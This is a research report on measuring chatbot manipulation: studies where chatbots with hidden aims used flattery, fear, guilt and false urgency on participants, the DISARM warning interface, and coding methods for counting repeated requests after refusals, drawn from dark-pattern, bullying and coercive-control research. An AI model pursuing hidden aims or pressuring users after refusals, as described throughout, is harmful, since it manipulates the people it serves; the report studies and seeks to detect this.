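Researchers who count a chatbot's manipulative tactics often treat the count as a measure of risk. That makes sense if conversations with more tactics also change people's beliefs more. Three studies from 2026 examined tactics in conversations with real people and measured their beliefs before and after. Two found little connection between the tactics and the changes in belief. In the third, people changed their minds much less when they could see the tactics labelled, which does not contradict the other two findings.

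### Labels for 1,035 conversations

Shen and colleagues call their dataset and its underlying taxonomy PUPPET. Each of their 1,035 participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds and rated the statement again.

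The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the chatbot. Two versions had a harmful hidden aim, two had a beneficial hidden aim, and two had no hidden aim. The four with hidden aims also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. One version in each pair also used a profile of the participant. Ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, counting moves in both directions.

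GPT-4o then judged all the conversations, using prompts from earlier research. Some prompts came from MentalManip, a dataset of film dialogues, and CLAIM, a dataset of courtroom conversations. Others came from PersuSafety, which tests whether language models will use unethical persuasion, and AI-LieDar, which tests whether they lie.

| What GPT-4o judged | Scale | Correlation with the size of the belief change |
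|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (MentalManip prompt) | Yes or no | −0.022 |
| Manipulation (CLAIM prompt) | Yes or no | 0.039 |
| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety prompt) | Yes or no | −0.023 |
| Lying (AI-LieDar prompt) | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.007 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness, averaged | 1 to 5 | −0.021 |
| Overall persuasiveness (PersuSafety prompt) | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |

With this many conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.06 either way, so the true values of the first five are unlikely to be much above 0.1. Only the last is statistically significant, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much people's beliefs changed. It is also the only one based on a general impression of how persuasive the chatbot was, rather than on tactics or honesty. Shen and colleagues regard finding manipulative language and predicting its effect as different tasks,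 and they don't conclude that the detectors are useless.

GPT-4o read each conversation from start to finish, so these results are evidence against the labels but not against labelling one turn at a time. To test turn-by-turn labelling, researchers would have to apply the same categories to the same conversations both by turn and as a whole, then compare how well each set of labels matched the changes in belief.

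PUPPET also has its own list of 17 tactics, none of which is repeating a request. Its example of the foot-in-the-door tactic is closer to door-in-the-face, because the chatbot describes the full programme as a big commitment and suggests a free trial instead.

### How a real effect can look like zero

Tactics could still have an effect even if the correlation is near zero, because Shen and colleagues compared the labels with the size of the change and not its direction. Suppose users who are flattered move 10 points towards the chatbot's position, and users who aren't move 10 points away. Flattery then makes a difference of 20 points, but the correlation is zero because the size of the change is 10 in both groups.

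Yes-or-no labels also don't record how often a tactic appears. A conversation with one flattering remark gets the same label as one with flattery in every message, so even perfectly accurate labels couldn't show whether more flattery has more effect.

A third possibility is that the chatbot uses more tactics on people who are hard to persuade, much as doctors give the most medicine to the sickest patients. In that case, the tactics could work and still appear to have no effect.

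This problem would be worse for persistent pressure, because only people who have refused can be asked again. A researcher who correlated repeated requests with sales in a budgeting app's logs might conclude that asking again puts people off, even if every repeated request made a sale more likely.

### Asking a model to predict the change

Shen and colleagues also tested prediction without the labels. They gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 and was highest for GPT-4o. Adding the participant's age, income, personality scores and other details made little difference for most of the models.

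These figures look far better than those in the table, but the two tasks are not equally hard. The models were predicting the direction of the change as well as its size, and they knew where each person had started. The starting point alone is a useful clue. Someone who begins at 95 can rise by only 5 points, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. If the first and second ratings are equally spread out and correlate at ρ, the first rating correlates with the change at

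−√((1 − ρ) / 2).

With ρ = 0.7, a value chosen for illustration, that is −0.39. A program that predicted a drift back towards the middle, without reading the conversation, could then do as well as the weakest of the four models. Shen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a prediction based on the first rating alone, so it is hard to tell how much the conversations improved the models' predictions.

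The models' errors were also large. Beliefs changed by nearly 16 points on average, so a program that always predicted no change would be wrong by that much. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Without the personal details, the other three models were wrong by between 15.6 and 16.6 points, slightly better than that program at best. They could rank people to some extent by how their beliefs would change, but they predicted the size of the change poorly.

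The models may still have used information that the tactic labels leave out, since they had access to the participant's replies. A reply such as "I hadn't thought of that" is a better clue to the participant's next rating than the chatbot's flattery is. In the previous section, two users of the budgeting app received identical messages and differed only in their replies. A prediction based on the whole conversation can use such differences, which a list of the chatbot's tactics omits.

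### More cues, much the same result

Researchers can randomly choose who talks to a more manipulative chatbot, so that resistant users don't distort the comparison. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine such experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

About a third of the participants read cards that argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds. In one version, the model was instructed to pursue a hidden goal by using specific manipulative cues. In the other, it had the hidden goal but was not instructed to use the cues, and was told not to deceive people or invent information.

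In the public policy conversations, a language model checked every reply for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, but not repetition. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. Over five replies, that is an average of 1.5 replies with a cue, compared with 0.4.

People who talked to either version were more likely than those who read the cards to become firmer in a view that fitted the model's goal, switch to the model's side or agree to sign a petition. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures, or on donations, even though one used cues more than three times as often as the other.

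This is better evidence than the correlations in PUPPET, but the two versions also had different instructions about deception, so the cues were not the only difference between them. Results on the other topics were mixed. The version told to use cues made more people firmer in their views about investments but changed more minds about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether cues explain the investment and supplement results.

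Akbulut and colleagues also found that, in the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had disparaged a group of people or made the user doubt the world around them. They treat these results as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting.

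If the pattern is real, it suggests another reason why totals predict so little. If an appeal to guilt made people 5 percentage points less likely to agree and a disparaging remark made them 5 points more likely, a conversation with both would have a score of two and no overall effect. A conversation with two disparaging remarks would have the same score but make people 10 points more likely to agree. The PersuSafety label for "any unethical strategy" has a similar problem, because it treats every strategy the same.

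This study labelled single replies, whereas Shen and colleagues labelled whole conversations. The number or presence of tactics did not predict changes in belief well in either study. The studies differ in too many ways to compare the two units of labelling properly, but applying the same tactic labels to longer stretches of text seems unlikely to fix the problem.

There is reason to count tactics even if they don't predict changes in belief. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, because it interferes with people's reasoning whether or not they change their minds. On that view, a chatbot that tries to frighten someone and fails has still done something wrong. But a company that takes this position should present its count as a record of what the chatbot did, not as an estimate of how many people it influenced.

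### Why labels worked as a warning

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, used tactic labels to protect people during the conversation. All 488 participants asked the same chatbot for advice. It had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions, and it drew on PUPPET's 17 tactics. For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM labelled the chatbot's tactics.

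After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it contained emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, along with the tactic's name, an explanation and the hidden aim it might serve.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Their confidence in their ratings rose by about the same amount in both groups.

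Tactic labels can protect people well even though they predict little about changes in belief, because researchers and participants use them for different purposes. Researchers want to know how far one person's belief moved compared with others', and the presence of flattery is a poor guide to that. Participants learn from a label that the chatbot has a hidden aim, which is a reason to distrust everything it says, including the replies without a label.

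For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the tags were on the right replies. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, and the notice might have produced most of the effect. A further study could give some people only the notice and others the full interface with tags on randomly chosen replies. If random tags worked as well as the original ones, the benefit would come from the warning rather than the labelling.

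### A summary of the whole conversation

Smith and colleagues added a summary to DISARM because a tag on one reply can't show what has happened across the conversation. The summary gives the share of replies that used a tactic, the tactics found, and the number of replies that served each hidden aim. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but most of the twelve people who tried it ignored it, and some found it overwhelming. The final version collapses into a corner and expands briefly when there is new information.

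A summary like this would help the budgeting user somewhat. It could show that two of the assistant's four replies in a session promoted a paid plan, which is more informative than two separate tags. But the count would restart each session, so the user would never see the total of six. It would also omit the user's refusals, because it counts only what the assistant does.

### Whether anyone can find the tactics

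In DISARM, the chatbot planned each reply before writing it, so the interface could read the tactics from the plan instead of detecting them in the text. Users and outside auditors of a real product wouldn't normally have access to such a plan, so Smith and colleagues also tried labelling the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their kappa ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. A language model labelled the same replies, but its labels barely matched theirs (kappa 0.010 to 0.106), so they gave up on the classifier and used the plans.

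Agreement was much higher in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, whose chatbot had scripted dark patterns. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot's manipulation subtle after people in the earlier trial recognized a more obvious version without help. Subtle manipulation is probably closer to what an auditor would face.

Poor labels could produce weak correlations even if tactics have a strong effect. If two coders' labels correlate at 0.42 (treating kappa as a correlation) and their errors are independent, each coder's labels correlate with the truth at √0.42, or about 0.65. If the true correlation between a tactic and the change in belief were 0.30, the correlation measured with one coder's labels would be about 0.19. A classifier that correlates with the coders at 0.10 would correlate with the truth at about 0.10 / 0.65 = 0.15, and the correlation measured with its labels would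 be 0.30 × 0.15, or less than 0.05.

That is about the size of the correlations in PUPPET. Shen and colleagues used a different judge and different prompts, so this calculation can't correct their figures. But it does show that their results could mean either that the tactics have little effect or that GPT-4o put the labels in the wrong places, and collecting more conversations wouldn't help to tell which.

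### What users wrote back

Smith and colleagues used DISARM to sort the users' 1,927 messages into 16 kinds of response. In a test on 20 conversations, three coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, much better than the agreement on the chatbot's tactics. People often say openly that they disagree or want something else, whereas a manipulative chatbot has a reason to hide what it is doing.

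One category, *bias/agenda callout*, is for users who complain about a pattern across the conversation rather than a single remark. For example, one participant told the chatbot "it feels like you are steering me to only that option". Labels for single turns rarely refer to a pattern over many turns, and this one shows that coders can apply such a label, although here the user has already noticed and described the pattern. The category accounts for 3.2% of messages, even though the interface was pointing out manipulation as people chatted.

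The budgeting user never complains about a pattern, so an annotator would record nothing in this category. The annotator would probably code the five refusals as *explicit refusal*, which covers declining a specific suggestion or request and accounts for 6.6% of messages. The annotator would still have to check what the chatbot asked for next to identify a re-ask.

Some kinds of reply also correlated with changes in users' beliefs. People who went along with the chatbot in a larger share of their messages moved further towards its position (r = 0.28). Those who argued against its claims moved a little less (r = −0.13), as did those who expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger (r = −0.22). Accusing the chatbot of manipulation did not reliably correlate with the direction in which people moved. These correlations are modest, but most are larger than any that the tactic detectors achieved in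 PUPPET. People who were hard to persuade may simply have argued more, so the correlations don't show that arguing back protects anyone.

### Chatbots that were built to back off

None of the three studies tested persistent pressure, and DISARM's chatbot was designed to avoid it. To keep the chatbot unpredictable, Smith and colleagues had it drop any tactic or hidden aim after three uses, never pursue the same aim two turns in a row, and back off when the user resisted. If the budgeting assistant followed these rules, it would ease off after the first refusal at turn 2. Even if it ignored the refusals, it would have to drop the offer after turn 6.

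These rules were reasonable for a study of warnings, because a chatbot that kept pushing the same thing would have made its aim obvious. But the 15-point change in the group without DISARM therefore came from a chatbot that backed off when people resisted. A more persistent one might have changed people's minds more, or irritated them and changed their minds less.

Smith and colleagues found no connection between conversation length and change in belief (r = 0.05). This is weak evidence about persistence, because everyone with DISARM sent between seven and ten messages, and a longer conversation may not have included more requests. In PUPPET, too, each person had one conversation of limited length and gave the second rating soon after it ended. Shen and colleagues didn't check whether the change lasted, and no participant returned to a chatbot that remembered an earlier refusal.

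Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how repetitive the model's arguments were. Participants found the model most repetitive on food supplements, the topic on which it was least effective. But they also found it less knowledgeable and less engaging on that topic, and the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive, so repetition may not have contributed to the model's lower effectiveness.

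Belief may be the wrong thing to measure. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to commit to an action or give up money, but less likely to become firmer in their beliefs. Differences between countries could have many causes, but the result shows that actions and beliefs don't always change together. If the budgeting user subscribed only to stop the offers, all three studies would record no change in belief. The study by Akbulut and colleagues also tracked what people did with their money, so it would at least record the purchase.

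## How other fields define and measure repeated pressure

Researchers who study apps, online bullying, couples and domestic abuse had to find ways to record repeated pressure before chatbots made it easy to apply. In each field, some moved from labelling single screens, posts or incidents to judging longer stretches of behaviour. Longer stretches show more, but they take more work to label, and the labels are easier to dispute.

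### Nagging in apps

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010, and his list of eleven types had no category for repeated requests. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) added one, which they called nagging, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*. They collected 118 examples over two months, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and news sites, and tried to sort them into Brignull's types. Some strategies didn't fit, so they coded all the examples again without a fixed list and arrived at nagging and four other broad strategies.

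They define nagging in two slightly different ways. In the text, it is a minor redirection of expected functionality that "may persist over one or more interactions". In their summary diagram, it persists "beyond one or more interactions". A single pop-up could meet the first definition, but the second seems to require that the pop-up return. Neither definition requires the user to have refused anything.

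One of their examples is an Instagram message asking users to turn on notifications, with only "Not Now" and "OK" as answers. A single screenshot shows that users can't refuse permanently, but not how often the message returns. According to deceptive.design, a website that catalogues such designs, Instagram kept showing the message for months. The site compares nagging to a tax on time and attention, like the cost of refusing in the inequality n × c > L. In another example, Uber drivers who tried to stop work for the day got a prompt to continue until they reached an arbitrary goal.

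Studies that count nagging often don't record how many times it occurs. *Linguistic Dead-Ends and Alphabet Soup*, a 2023 study of Japanese apps, found nagging in 43% of them. The researchers noted whether each dark pattern occurred once or several times in an app. They classed a pop-up asking for a rating as nagging even though they had marked it as a single occurrence. *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (2026) reports nagging in 28 of 30 apps, but the researchers recorded each pattern only once per app so that repeated instances wouldn't skew the totals. This is sensible for comparing patterns, but it gives an app that requests a rating twice the same entry as one that requests it fifty times.

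Automated tools have a similar limitation. *AidUI* (2023) describes a detector for patterns visible on a single screen, and leaves those that involve several screens and actions for later work. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares eight detection tools, only two of which, AidUI and UIGuard, were described as able to recognise nagging. Both work from images. About half of AidUI's nagging alerts were correct (a precision of 0.52), as were two-thirds of UIGuard's (0.67). Even a tool with a perfect score would only recognise the kind of pop-up that people label as nagging, because one image can't show whether the user closed the same pop-up yesterday.

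Benharrak, Zindulka and Buschek (2024), in *Deceptive Patterns of Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*, apply the idea to software that helps people write. They imagine a chatbot that keeps interrupting with suggestions for services the user has already declined. The example includes a refusal, which the 2018 definitions leave out, so it is very close to a re-ask. But it came from a brainstorming session, and they don't claim that any product behaves this way.

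### Following a customer through Amazon's cancellation pages

*Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (2023) proposes *temporal analysis of dark patterns*, a method that examines a user's whole path through a service. The paper demonstrates the method on the process for cancelling a paid Amazon Prime membership, which Amazon internally called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

Once subscribers found the start of this process, each page asked them to stay, even though they had already said they wanted to leave. The first page described the benefits they had used and let them keep the benefits, continue to cancel, or get a reminder later. Only "Continue to Cancel" led to the next page. Anyone who chose another option had to start again if they still wanted to cancel. The second page showed how much they could save by paying annually and again asked whether they wanted to keep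 the membership.

The researchers analysed this at three levels. On individual pages, they marked features such as a prominent reminder button. Across pages, they recorded which patterns continued or returned, and found nagging throughout. For the whole service, they compared how easy it was to join with how hard it was to leave. Brignull called this contrast a "roach motel". It doesn't appear on any single page, so someone labelling pages separately couldn't record it.

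The length of Amazon's cancellation process depends on how one counts. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* describes a five-page process, while Manikandan, a law student writing about the case, describes four pages, six clicks and 15 options. A chatbot study would have the same difficulty deciding where a sequence of requests begins.

Temporal analysis takes a lot of expert work. The researchers had to reconstruct the cancellation process from screenshots in a legal complaint. One of them first identified each pattern and all three then confirmed it, so we don't know how far they would have agreed if they had worked independently. They say the method may not suit large surveys of many websites. They also argue that the patterns amplify each other, but they didn't test this on users. To find out how many people the extra pages kept from cancelling, an experiment would have to compare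 the full process with a shorter one.

*Deception by Design* (2026) later applied the method to a McDonald's ordering kiosk. The study traced a hurried customer's typical path through twelve steps, including attempts to sell extra items and a request for a donation, but didn't map every branch. A kiosk has a limited number of screens, so others could check the remaining branches later. A chatbot's next message depends on what the user types, so the number of possible paths has no practical limit, and researchers would need to sample real conversations.

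### What the Amazon case settled

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel. The two sides settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, with an estimated 35 million consumers affected. It also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel the same way they joined. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt.

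The case doesn't establish that asking repeatedly is illegal in itself. The complaint combined the cancellation process with unwanted enrolment and unclear buttons, and a settlement doesn't decide how much each part mattered. Nagging alone may be harder to challenge. Hung (2021), in *Keeping Consumers In The Dark*, lists the narrow legal meaning of "substantial injury" among the obstacles, and one more pop-up does a user very little harm.

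*Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) suggests a comparison that could help. On this view, whether a company violates people's autonomy depends on whether the time, effort and emotional strain of leaving are unreasonable compared with the process the company could have offered. Leaving can be harder than joining without violating autonomy. For the budgeting assistant, the alternative might be a version that stopped after the first no. The user would then have refused once instead of five times, so the actual version required four extra refusals. Whether four is unreasonable is still a matter of judgement, but the comparison at least separates the burden of the first offer from the burden of the repeated ones.

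### From single posts to whole threads

Cyberbullying researchers have included repetition in their definition from the start. *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020) lists five criteria in its title, and imbalance refers to a difference in power between bully and target. Yet many datasets consist of isolated posts, so an annotator can recognise an insult but can't tell whether the writer has been sending insults for a month.

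Some researchers therefore collect a post together with all its comments. They call this a "session", but this report uses *thread* to avoid confusion with a chatbot session. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022) lists six datasets of this kind. A thread lets annotators see who is insulting whom, whether the target replies, and whether others join in. When Homa Hosseinmardi and her colleagues had people label whole Instagram threads, they asked about aggression and bullying separately. Some threads full of swearing turned out not to be bullying, which a filter for abusive words would miss.

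Reading threads takes time. The Instagram researchers collected 3,165,000 threads but had only a small sample labelled, as happened with more than 650,000 threads from the video service Vine. *SCCD* (2025) presents a Chinese dataset that includes details such as the time of each post. Its annotators labelled individual comments within their threads, so a reader can see both the overall pattern and the comments that produced it. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) attributes the dataset's small size to the expense of this work.

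It takes less work to classify each message automatically and add up the results. *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* measured repetition by counting how many messages in a thread were aggressive, how many of those came from the same author, and how many users had posted one. The last two counts distinguish one person who sends ten insults from ten people who send one each, although the target receives ten either way. The method works because each insult is recognisable by itself. It would give the budgeting assistant a score of zero, since none of its six offers is aggressive.

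A thread can also be too short to show repetition. A bully who leaves one insult under each of ten photographs appears only once in each thread. Reading the budgeting assistant's sessions separately creates the same problem. One early dataset, from the social network MySpace, instead used a moving window, which shifts along the conversation in overlapping stretches. If an annotator read four consecutive assistant turns at a time, with the user's replies, and moved the window forward one turn at a time across all three sessions, each of the five re-asks would appear in at least one window with an earlier refusal. But if the assistant waited five turns between offers, a four-turn window would never contain two of them.

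### Couples who demand and withdraw

Psychologists who study couples describe a pattern called *demand–withdraw*, in which one partner presses for a change and the other avoids the subject or falls silent. Andrew Christensen and Christopher Heavey filmed couples discussing a change that one partner wanted and then a change that the other wanted. Observers watched a whole discussion before rating each partner on scales for behaviours such as blaming, pressing for change and withdrawing, so they didn't have to decide whether any particular sentence was a demand.

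Trained observers generally reach good reliability on these scales, but researchers often average the ratings of several observers, which makes the final scores more reliable than one person's judgement. If any two observers' ratings correlate at r, and their errors are independent, the average of k observers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one observer has a reliability of r = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the average of four observers has a reliability of 0.8. A company that read the published figure of 0.8 and then hired one annotator would get only 0.5. To match the published figure, it would have to pay four people to read every conversation.

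A single rating for the whole discussion also hides the order of events. A wife may say she nags because her husband won't talk, while he says he won't talk because she nags. High ratings for her demands and his withdrawal fit both accounts. Christensen and Heavey varied the topic and found that wives demanded and husbands withdrew more clearly when the couple discussed a change the wife wanted, so the roles depended partly on who wanted the change. Researchers can't easily make the same comparison with the budgeting assistant, because the company always wants the sale.

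The order is easier to establish in a chat log, because annotators can locate the first offer and the first refusal in the text. But the budgeting user refuses openly, while a withdrawing partner may just change the subject. If a user ignores an offer and asks about groceries, annotators have to decide whether that counts as a refusal.

### Counts and overall scores in counselling

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people, such as heavy drinkers, find their own reasons to change. Counsellors are supposed to avoid arguing clients into changing, so supervisors need a way to check how hard they press. In one widely used scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, coders listen to about twenty minutes of a session. They count behaviours such as questions, confrontations and attempts to persuade, and they also rate the whole excerpt from 1 to 5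 on qualities such as empathy and partnership.

In the first published tests of the scheme, coders agreed very closely on question counts but only fairly well on the global scores. Questions are easy to recognise, whereas empathy requires a judgement about the whole exchange. Global scores may also look unreliable because most trained counsellors get similar ones. If nearly everyone scores 3 or 4, a one-point disagreement between coders is large compared with the real differences between counsellors.

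The two measures can still correct each other. A counsellor who never confronts a client but keeps steering every answer back to the same advice could have no confrontations counted and still score low for partnership. A later version of the scheme also counts persuasion separately depending on whether the counsellor had permission, for example because the client asked for advice. This rule would distinguish the two budgeting users who received identical messages, because one had asked to hear about the plan again and the other had refused it.

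However, a twenty-minute recording of one session leaves out what happened the week before. If a counsellor gave the same unwanted advice once in each of six sessions, any one recording might get only one count of persuasion and a reasonable global score.

### Coercive control and the trouble with incidents

In his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, the sociologist Evan Stark criticized the usual practice among police and researchers of treating domestic violence as a series of assaults and judging its seriousness by the injuries. He argued that this hides the continuing loss of freedom that many victims experience. An abuser may take a partner's money, cut her off from friends and make rules about what she wears. The assaults may be frequent but minor, and on some days there may be none because she is already afraid. A record of separate incidents then makes the abuse look mild or intermittent.

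The law in England and Wales adopted a similar idea in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015. The offence requires a person to engage "repeatedly or continuously" in controlling or coercive behaviour towards someone with whom they have a close personal connection, such as a partner. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the person must have known, or been in a position where they should have known, that it would. The effect is serious if the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or if serious alarm or distress substantially affected their daily life. The prosecution can therefore rely on acts that would not be crimes individually if together they meet these conditions.

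Critics object that such definitions are vague. The Act doesn't define "controlling or coercive" or set a number of occasions for "repeatedly". Many couples check each other's spending, so a jury may struggle to decide when this becomes control. The offence can also be hard to prove because much of the evidence concerns private conversations over several years. A victim may not remember dates, and a single text message asking where she is could look like concern.

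Requiring a serious effect partly answers the objection, since it excludes most ordinary quarrels. In cases that don't involve fear of violence, someone who reasonably believed they were acting in the other person's best interests also has a defence. Amazon made a similar complaint of vagueness against the FTC, and the court rejected it, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). But proving a pattern still takes more evidence than proving one assault, and a broad definition leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

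### What carries over to chat logs

The two budgeting users show how differently these methods would treat the same messages. Both received six offers, but the first refused five times and the second kept asking for reminders.

| Method | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Recording nagging once per app | Probably present | Probably present, unless the coder reads the replies |
| Counting aggressive messages | 0 | 0 |
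| Mapping the whole path | Six offers, with a refusal after each of the first five | Six offers, following the user's questions and requests |
| Rating pressure over the whole history | Probably moderate or high | Low |
| Counting persuasion without permission | 6 | 0 |

All three methods that separate the users take into account what the user said. The count of persuasion without permission comes closest to a count of re-asks, but it is one higher because it includes the first offer, which the user had not yet declined.

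Chat logs also avoid the reliance on memory that is a problem in much of the research on people. Partners in studies of couples often fill in questionnaires about how they usually argue, and victims of abuse may have to describe events from years earlier. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) asked 80 smartphone users to describe occasions when they disliked how an automated system spoke to them. Eleven of them then collected examples for a week as notifications arrived. Participants complained about messages that were pushy, guilt-tripping or passive-aggressive. But people are more likely to remember an app that claimed to miss them than the fourth of six polite offers. A log contains all six offers and the user's exact replies, and it can show how many days passed between offers.

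A log contains everything typed in the conversation it covers, but not the two e-mails the same company sent the user about the paid plan, or the user's sigh before typing "no". Researchers who want to know how the user felt still have to ask. The company usually holds the logs, and an outside researcher may get only single sessions, with nothing to link those from the same person.

The thresholds for harm are harder to apply to AI systems. Bullying involves aggression, and the English offence requires a close relationship and a serious effect on the victim. The budgeting app is only mildly irritating, and its user can close it at any time. A companion chatbot that someone talks to every night could come closer to the situations Stark described, particularly if it discouraged the person from seeing friends. But that would depend on what it said and how that affected the person, and counting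 its requests wouldn't establish either.

The objection about vagueness also applies to AI systems, although it is weaker when there is a log. A company could limit its system to repeating a refused request once a month, and anyone with the full log could check the dates. They would still need written rules for what counts as a refusal and what counts as the same request.

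## Coding methods that register repetition and escalation

To count re-asks, annotators need both the assistant's messages and the user's replies, in order, starting from the first request.

| Method | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linking requests to refusals | A user's full history | The number and share of refusals that a re-ask followed |
| Marking episodes | A user's full history | Stretches of several turns, each with a start, an end and a label |
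| Scoring whole conversations | One complete conversation, or the full history | One score |
| Lag-sequential analysis | Labelled acts in order, preferably from many users | How often one act follows another, compared with how often it occurs anyway |
| Running total | Labelled turns as they arrive | A number that rises with each request and can set off an alarm |

### Linking each request to earlier refusals

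For every request, the annotator records what the assistant asked for and whether the user answered yes, no, not now or nothing at all. The annotator then links the request to any earlier "no" to the same thing. The re-ask rate is

re-ask rate = refusals followed by a re-ask / all refusals.

In the budgeting transcript, a re-ask follows each of the five refusals. An annotator who reads one session at a time finds only three of the five re-asks.

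Most of the difficulty lies in the rules for linking a request to earlier turns. One workable rule treats two requests as the same if agreeing to either would lead to the same purchase or action. If the system has already asked the user to buy a £6 plan, offering a free week that turns into that plan unless the user cancels would count as asking again, while offering a free week that just ends would not. The codebook could also treat a refusal as no longer in force once the user brings the subject up again, and treat "ask me on payday" as permission to ask then.

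These rules can change the result. The other budgeting user, who received identical messages but kept asking for reminders, never refused, so there is no rate to calculate. But if a codebook defined every answer other than yes as a refusal, that user would have five refusals, five re-asks and also a rate of 100%.

An average re-ask rate can also hide the worst cases. Suppose 990 users refuse once and the assistant drops the request, while ten others refuse five times each and the assistant asks again every time. Re-asks follow only 50 of the 1,040 refusals, a low rate of 4.8%, even though the assistant ignored every refusal from those ten users. Researchers should therefore report how many re-asks each user received as well as the rate.

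The rate can also be too low if the log ends soon after a refusal. If the budgeting log stopped at turn 11, the rate would fall to 80%, because the assistant hadn't yet had a chance to ignore the fifth refusal. Medical researchers deal with this problem by measuring the time until an event and treating a patient who leaves the study early as unfinished, not as cured. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes a similar method for chatbots and mental health, estimating how many turns usually pass before the first sign of high risk. For re-asks, coders would count the turns from each refusal to the next re-ask. In the budgeting transcript, the count would be two every time.

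### Recording the size of each request

Links alone don't register escalation, so the annotator also has to record the size of each request. A simple score, a form of Kendall's tau, compares every pair of requests in a series. It takes the number of pairs in which the later request is larger, subtracts the number in which it is smaller, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If the requests are for a free trial, then a month's subscription, then a year's, all three pairs rise and the score is 1. If the order is month, trial, year, two pairs rise and one falls, so the score is 1/3. The order year, month, trial scores −1, as a door-in-the-face sequence would.

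The budgeting assistant's six offers make 15 pairs, none of which rises or falls, so the escalation score is 0. The score is correct, but it doesn't capture repetition, so a study of persistent pressure needs to measure both.

The score requires ranking requests by size. Prices are easy to rank, but it is much harder to rank a companion chatbot's question about a user's loneliness against its request that the user stay up another hour. Short series also give very little information, since two requests of different sizes can only score 1 or −1.

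### Marking episodes

Some pressure occurs in turns that contain no request. For example, the budgeting assistant might remark at turn 3 on how long all this typing takes, which would set up its offer at turn 4. An annotator can include such turns by marking episodes, stretches of conversation that each belong to one attempt to pressure the user, and listing the first and last turn of each.

The weakness is that annotators choose where an episode starts and ends. In the budgeting transcript, one annotator might start the episode at turn 2, with the first offer, and another at turn 4, with the first re-ask. Both choices are reasonable, but the usual kappa can't measure agreement between them because it requires everyone to have labelled the same units.

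Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, developed versions of it for this situation. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, treats a text as a continuous line on which annotators mark their own stretches. The general form of alpha stays the same:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let Anna mark turns 2 to 12 and Ben turns 4 to 12, and count each turn as inside or outside the episode. They disagree about turns 2 and 3, so the observed disagreement is 2/12, or 0.1667. Between them they made 24 decisions, 20 "inside" and 4 "outside". Two decisions drawn at random from the 24 would differ with probability

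2 × 20 × 4 / (24 × 23) = 0.2899,

which gives alpha = 1 − 0.1667 / 0.2899 ≈ 0.425. Krippendorff's own coefficients work out the chance disagreement from whole stretches instead of single turns, so their values would be different.

Suppose the log continues for another 28 turns without any offers, and both annotators leave those turns unmarked. Anna and Ben still disagree only about turns 2 and 3, but alpha rises to 0.87. A study with long, uneventful transcripts can therefore report high agreement even if its annotators disagree about where an episode begins.

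Counting turns as inside or outside an episode can also miss a disagreement altogether. A third annotator, Cara, marks three episodes, one for each session (turns 2 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12). She and Anna agree on which turns are inside an episode, so the simplified alpha is 1. But Anna has recorded one attempt with six offers and Cara three attempts with two offers each, which is the disagreement that matters most for a study of persistence.

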